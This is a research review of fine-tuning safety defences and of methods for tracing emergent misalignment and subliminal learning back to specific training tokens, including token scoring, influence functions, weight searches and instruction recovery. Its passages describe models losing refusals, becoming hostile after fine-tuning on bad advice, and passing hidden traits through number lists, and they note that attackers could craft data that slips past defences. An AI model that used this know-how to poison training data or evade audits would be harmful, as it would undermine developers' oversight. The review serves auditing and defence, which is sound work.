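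Masks and penalties also fail in different ways. The tokens that remain after masking can still weaken refusals. On data without explicit harm, TOSS's win rates on the two safety tests were only 57.6% and 55.8%. A penalty limits change from any cause, but only on the customer's own text. If that text contains no harmful requests, neither PACT nor Qi and colleagues' objective measures how the model would respond to one, so any protection has to carry over from the predictions the penalty does restrain.

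If a few tokens decide whether a model refuses, a small change can make it refuse or comply. Guo and colleagues examined the internals of a model that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. Its later layers still raised the scores of refusal tokens, but the scores of compliant tokens rose higher. Starting the response with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful responses without retraining, and a few safety examples restored much of the refusal behaviour. The model could evidently still recognise harmful requests. The damage is therefore easy to repair, but a company must first notice it, and tests of the customer's task may not reveal it.

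A defence that works on one model may fail on another. Wang and colleagues also tested Safe LoRA and AsFT, two defences that restrict how the parameters change. After training on school mathematics with 10% harmful data, Safe LoRA left 9.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses harmful but 57.0% of Gemma-2-9B's. AsFT left 7.0% harmful for Llama-3.2-1B but 95.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. With PACT, the harmful share varied less, from zero to 29.5% across four models, but the tests used harmful data from a single public collection. Someone who knows which positions, words or kinds of harm a defence covers could write training data that avoids them, and Qi and colleagues expect attackers to do this.

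Most of these defences also require the company to run the fine-tuning itself. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it with the ordinary loss instead. Recovery examples still have some effect in that case, because they have already changed the weights, but they held up poorly against deliberately harmful data.

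## Tracing bad behaviour to tokens in the training data

A company may fine-tune an assistant on medical questions and discover only afterwards that it gives hostile answers about history or relationships. An auditor would have the base model, the fine-tuned model and perhaps the training data, and would want to know which tokens caused the behaviour.

*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) traces this problem to a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, a result they called emergent misalignment. Other groups have since caused it deliberately with bad medical, financial and sports advice. When the prompts gave an educational reason for the insecure code, the same code mostly didn't cause the wider misalignment. A token's effect therefore depends on its context, so a list of dangerous words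 wouldn't be enough to find the cause.

### Scoring tokens by how much the model changed

Masud and Parvez studied a public version of Llama-3.1-8B that another group had fine-tuned on 7,049 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers. They kept 200 examples for testing and scored the 409,330 response tokens in the rest. A token's score is the change in its log-probability between the two models:

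$$s_t = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a patient asks about stopping antibiotics, and the training answer is "It is completely safe to stop the antibiotics early." With invented probabilities, three of the tokens score as follows:

| Token | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| completely | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.71 |
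| safe | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| antibiotics | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.05 |

This score measures only how training changed the likelihood of the token in the training text, and it is positive if that token became more likely. KL and JS divergence instead compare the models' whole predictions. Calculating the score requires one pass of each model over the data and no gradients.

Masud and Parvez also calculated a second score by adding only a quarter of the LoRA update to the base model and dividing the change in each token's log-probability by 0.25. If the quarter update raises the probability of "completely" from 0.02 to 0.05, its second score is 3.67. This score approximates the inner product of the token's gradient with the whole update, so it measures how far training on that token alone would move the model in the same direction as the full training did. The rank correlation between the two scores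 was 0.81.

A small share of the tokens accounted for much of the positive score. The top 1% accounted for 9.6% of it, the top 5% for 32.4% and the top 10% for 50.5%. In a Qwen model trained on the same kind of advice, the top 5% accounted for 31.2%.

This concentration is partly a result of how the score is calculated. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token's score can't exceed its surprisal under the base model. In the example, the highest possible score was 3.91 for "completely" and 0.22 for "antibiotics". Most tokens in fluent text are predictable, so most must have low scores whatever the model learned. The rank correlation between score and surprisal was 0.68.

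### Certainty or content

Masud and Parvez used word lists to classify tokens and found that the highest-scoring 1% were mostly not medical. Medical terms made up 2.9% of all tokens but accounted for only 0.44% of the score in the top 1%. Words that express certainty, play down a risk or generalise, such as "completely", "just" and "usually", made up 5.3% of tokens and accounted for 12.9% of that score. Masud and Parvez suggest that emergent misalignment may depend less on the flawed advice itself than on how confidently the text states it.

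However, certainty words accounted for only about an eighth of the score in the top 1%, and medical terms for almost none, so most of the score came from words outside both lists. The certainty list is also broad. It includes "not", "can" and "good", and some of its words convey the false claim itself. In "It is completely safe to stop the antibiotics early", "completely" adds confidence, but "safe" makes the claim false. "Unnecessary" and the pieces of "isn't" in "isn't necessary", which were also among the top tokens, convey false claims in the same way. The word lists therefore can't separate confident style from wrong content.

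Certainty words might also score highly only because they are harder to predict than medical terms that the question has already mentioned. To check this, Masud and Parvez divided the tokens into five groups by surprisal and compared words only within each group. In Llama, certainty words were still over-represented at the top of every group, by a median factor of 1.86. In Qwen, the median factor was only 1.10, so surprisal explains most of the pattern in that model. However, the factor was still 1.59 in the two groups with the highest surprisal.

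*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) gives another reason to think that the form of the text matters. Human-written documents with harmful content didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but synthetic instruction–response pairs based on the same content did. The pairs differ in more than wording, though, because they train the model to give the harmful text as its own answer to a user.

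### Masking the high-scoring tokens

To test whether the high-scoring tokens cause the misalignment, Masud and Parvez trained new, smaller models on the same answers. One run used every response token, one masked the 40% with the highest scores, and one masked a random 40%.

Each model then answered eight non-medical questions 100 times. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

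| Model | Training | Misaligned answers (%) | Alignment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 0.0 | 95.2 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | All tokens | 8.6 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random 40% masked | 8.0 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Top 40% masked | 0.4 | 93.5 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 0.0 | 95.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | All tokens | 4.5 | 79.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Random 40% masked | 6.4 | 78.8 | 71.9 |
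| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Top 40% masked | 0.1 | 95.5 | 91.6 |

Misaligned answers fell from 69 to 3 out of 800 in Llama, and from 36 to 1 in Qwen. The random mask didn't reduce misalignment, so the choice of tokens mattered.

But 40% is a large share. The mask removed about 24 tokens from an average answer of about 60. Masud and Parvez describe this share as deliberately strong, and they didn't test smaller ones. The top 5% of tokens may hold a third of the score, but it is unknown whether masking only those tokens would prevent a third of the misalignment or all of it.

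The random mask also removed much less of the training signal. The top 10% of tokens account for half of the positive score, so the top 40% must account for at least two thirds, while a random 40% accounts for about 40%. High-scoring tokens also tend to have high surprisal, and therefore large gradients. Masking the 40% of tokens with the highest surprisal might have worked equally well, which would suggest that the effect comes from surprising tokens in general, not from a special link with misalignment. Masud and Parvez leave a surprisal-matched comparison to future work.

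Masking might also have prevented misalignment by preventing most of the learning. To check, Masud and Parvez measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, on the 200 bad answers they had set aside. In Llama it was 6.3 after ordinary training and 12.5 after masking the top tokens. Masking the top tokens made perplexity 3.7 times as high as random masking did on certainty words, but only 1.3 times as high on medical terms. They take this as a sign that the model still learned the medical content. But medical terms are fairly predictable from the question, so a model could predict them well without learning to give bad advice. Testing whether the model still gave wrong medical answers would settle this, because if it didn't, masking had much the same effect as skipping the training.

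These experiments used one kind of bad advice, one training run for each condition and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The confidence interval for ordinary training in Llama (3.0% to 14.9%) covers only variation in questions and answers, not between training runs.

Masks may still be reusable across models. Masud and Parvez calculated theirs on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and applied them to smaller models from the same families, and word scores in the two families had a rank correlation of 0.72. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored whole examples for their influence on emergent misalignment and checked the scores by retraining. Filtering examples by score could substantially strengthen or weaken the misalignment, but it worked best on the model that produced the scores.

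### Linking tokens to one particular behaviour

The *TAME* score measures a token's link to everything that changed in fine-tuning. If the training answers were shorter than the base model's, tokens that end a response early would score highly too. Data attribution instead starts from one output, such as a hostile answer, and estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to it.

Many methods use influence functions, which estimate how the loss on that output would change if training had given one example slightly less weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, split the estimate by token:

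$$\tau_t = \sum_{\ell} \nabla_\ell L(q)^{\top} H_\ell^{-1}\, g_{\ell,t}$$

Here $L(q)$ is the loss on the output in question, $g_{\ell,t}$ is the part of the training document's gradient in layer $\ell$ that comes from position $t$, and $H_\ell$ describes the curvature of the training loss. Dividing by the curvature gives more weight to directions in which parameters move easily. The token scores add up to the document's score, but a token's score does not measure the effect of deleting that token, because the gradient at each position also depends on the surrounding text.

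Averaging scores over a whole document can hide a few important tokens. Suppose one document has 300 tokens, five with a score of 1 and the rest with 0, while every token in another document scores 0.02. The averages are 0.017 and 0.02, so the second document ranks higher. If an auditor averages only the top ten tokens in each, the scores are 0.5 and 0.02, and the first document ranks higher.

Another problem is that an auditor usually calculates gradients on the finished model, which already predicts the important tokens well, so the factor $1-p$ makes those tokens' gradients small. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the usual loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Its gradient points in the same direction but lacks the factor $1-p$, so it is 100 times as large when $p = 0.99$.

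They tested both changes by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. In one test, 50 documents taught each fact, and misleading documents imitated the test questions. The simplest method, which multiplies gradients without a curvature correction, found 1% of the right documents when it used every token and the ordinary loss. It found 30% when it used only the top ten tokens, 35% when it used log-odds instead of the loss, and 100% with both changes. Across six methods and all the tests, the two changes together raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

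The benefit of choosing top tokens may depend on the data. On an existing benchmark of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. A larger fall in accuracy means the method found more of the documents that mattered. With an influence method called TRAK, using log-odds increased the fall from 8% to 40%. For methods that could score single tokens, using only the top ten tokens changed the fall by at most six points in either direction. All these tests trace one-word facts, while a harmful attitude may come from many small cues.

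The number of comparisons is another obstacle. Linking every token in Masud and Parvez's data to every token of one 100-token answer would require about 41 million scores. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider the classical methods impractical for this because they need a separate scoring pass for each token. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records each token's loss in every copy. If two tokens' losses tend to rise and fall together, it treats them as linked. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". These links make sense, but they don't show that the model learned one token from the other.

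Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, also avoid calculating a gradient for each training example. They train one copy of the model to make a given output more likely and another to make it less likely, then compare the two copies' losses on the training text. An auditor could use the two copies to score tokens against a single harmful answer, much as *TAME* scores them against the whole update. The researchers scored passages of up to 256 tokens using small models, so their results don't show how well this would work for individual tokens.

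### Form over content

A high influence score may reflect the format of an answer more than its meaning. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, lettered multiple choice, and structured data. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise, while those from the same benchmark in different kinds of format had a similarity of about zero.

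An auditor who searches for the source of a harmful numbered list could therefore find harmless numbered lists. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a gradient search for data resembling harmful examples returned lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. The *TAME* scores may have a similar bias. If an update mostly changes how answers sound, stylistic words will score highly whether or not they cause misalignment.

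*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence functions by training pairs of small models with and without the sentences that show a grammatical pattern or support a fact. The examples with high influence were relevant on average but often lacked the pattern or fact. Influence scores can therefore suggest where to look, but an auditor still needs to retrain the model without the suspected tokens or examples to learn whether they caused the behaviour.

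### Hidden traits in number sequences

Even when an auditor finds the right tokens, they may mean nothing to a reader. Cloud and colleagues found an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and trained a student model on the lists alone. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often. Misaligned behaviour could pass to a student in the same way. In their experiments, the effect required the teacher and student to start from the same base model.

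The signal is concentrated in a few positions. Schrodi and colleagues looked for "divergence tokens", the points where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. For example, after "12, 47," an owl-loving teacher would most likely write "63" and a cat-loving one "85". The number is a divergence token, but the comma after it is not, because both teachers would write it. Training only on divergence tokens preserved the transfer, and masking them weakened it, according to the account in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

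Liu and colleagues measured how much each token in a number list depends on the teacher's instructions:

$$g_t = \log p(y_t \mid \text{trait prompt}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(y_t \mid \text{neutral prompt } k)$$

They summed the absolute values of these differences. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total in lists from an owl-loving teacher and 71% in lists from a malicious one. A random sample of the malicious teacher's lists averaged about 39 tokens, so five tokens are about an eighth of a typical list.

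Such scores predict little about the effect of a single example. The correlation between an example's total score and the effect of one update on the student's preference was only 0.05 to 0.27. Liu and colleagues also sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average score and the change in its student was 0.77 to 0.85. An auditor could therefore use the scores to choose which batches of data to remove, but not to trace the change to a particular list, and probably not to a particular number.

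Zur and colleagues proposed that a number can be linked to an owl because some tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely, and vice versa. They found that telling a model it loved the number 087 made it more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, without any training. With the number 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. When they kept the teacher from writing low-probability tokens, which include many entangled ones, subliminal learning succeeded about 28% of the time instead of 60%. Entanglement may therefore contribute to subliminal learning, but it doesn't explain the whole effect.

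Other evidence limits this explanation. According to *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences could pass through number lists without entanglement. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four possible meanings of a link between an animal and a number. The two may become more likely together, their fixed output vectors may point in similar directions, a researcher may be able to read the animal from the model's internal state, or that state may control the answer. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

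The order of the numbers also matters. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each response, much less of the preference passed to the student. A list of suspicious numbers would therefore miss part of the signal, just as a list of dangerous words would miss part of it in insecure code.

The hidden signal may be simpler inside the model than in the text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a single direction in the teacher's activations accounts for most of the trait's transfer. Removing this direction while the teacher wrote the numbers nearly eliminated the transfer. Adding it to an ordinary model that had no instruction about the trait produced numbers that passed the trait on.

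The student's change may also act at positions far from the tokens that taught it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) switched on the trained LoRA component only at tokens shared by the training and test prompts, such as the fixed markers around each chat message. This reproduced the preference, but switching the component on only at the other tokens did not. Developers usually mask the loss on the shared tokens, so the divergent numbers can supply the training signal while the learned change acts through the prompt. The effect was unreliable in this study, appearing in only some open models and sometimes shifting sharply after small changes to the prompt.

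### What an auditor can do with different access

An auditor who has the training data and the models from before and after fine-tuning can run both models over the data, rank the tokens by how much more likely they became, and read the highest-scoring passages. The auditor can then mask those tokens, retrain, and test whether the behaviour disappears, with control runs that mask random tokens and equally surprising ones. This test works even if the tokens are numbers with no meaning to a reader. Subtracting the scores from a similar but harmless fine-tune, such as one on correct medical advice, also helps, because words that became more likely in both probably reflect the subject or style. The ranking requires log-probabilities for a given text, so a service that returns only generated answers isn't enough.

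An AI agent could do some of this work. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives an agent the two models, the training file and a set of tools, and asks it to rate the risk from 0 to 10. The test set has eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones. In one of the harmful fine-tunes, the bad examples are mixed with 990 ordinary ones, so an auditor who reads a small sample could easily miss them.

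Without the data, an auditor can still compare the two models' predictions on other text, or examine the weights. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal or colour, then searched the LoRA updates for the trait. For each candidate word $w$, they found the direction $\hat\tau_w$ that represents it inside the base model and measured how strongly the update writes along that direction:

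$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert \hat\tau_w^{\top} \Delta W_m \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over the updated matrices $\Delta W_m$ that write to the model's main internal state. Among 12,688 English words, the hidden trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The misses were close. "Kitten" ranked first for the students whose trait was cats, and "turquoise" ranked first for one whose trait was teal. Amjith and colleagues also compared the probabilities that students gave to 30 possible favourites. This method ranked the trait first for at most 17 students, while the weight search ranked it first for 25.

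The search shows what the model learned but not which tokens it learned this from. It has worked for simple concepts in one base model, and a trait such as dishonesty may not match a single word. Identifying a concept also doesn't identify a preference. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a teacher that loved cats (42%).

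An auditor who has the data and the base model can look for a hidden trait before anyone trains on the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the instruction that would make the base model most likely to write the data. In theory, if a model wrote the text while following a hidden instruction, no other instruction fits the text better on average. Their method, SALVE, first trains 128 input vectors to act as the best-fitting instruction, without changing the model. It then prompts the model to put that instruction into words and builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

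On number lists from teacher models that loved a particular animal, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best earlier method did so in 7 runs, and seven other methods in none. SALVE relied on a small difference in loss, which averaged 0.516 on the lists with the model's default instruction, 0.437 with the instructions SALVE recovered and 0.410 with the teachers' true instructions. SALVE also named the trait from lists that had not passed it to a student model, so a warning from SALVE doesn't always mean that ordinary fine-tuning on the data would change the model.

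When Hu and colleagues diluted the lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE found the trait whenever the mixture still changed the student. It was much less reliable when they had altered the teacher's activations to give it the preference. They also tested SALVE on readable preference data, using 25,000 pairs that other researchers' method had selected to make models flatter users or behave maliciously. For almost every model, at least one of three SALVE runs recovered an instruction that revealed the hidden aim. With randomly chosen pairs, SALVE nearly always produced generic instructions.

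To help find the tokens, an auditor could also use a recovered instruction as the trait prompt in Liu and colleagues' formula and score every token without a fine-tuned model. Neither study tested this combination. TOSS, which scores tokens with one harmful and one useful reference model, also works before the customer's fine-tuning, but the auditor must already have examples of the harm.

An auditor without access to either model can only inspect the text. This can work for openly bad advice, since Paulo and colleagues found that a simple harmfulness score also identified examples that contribute to emergent misalignment. It fails for number lists, where Cloud and colleagues found that language models couldn't tell which animal the teacher preferred.
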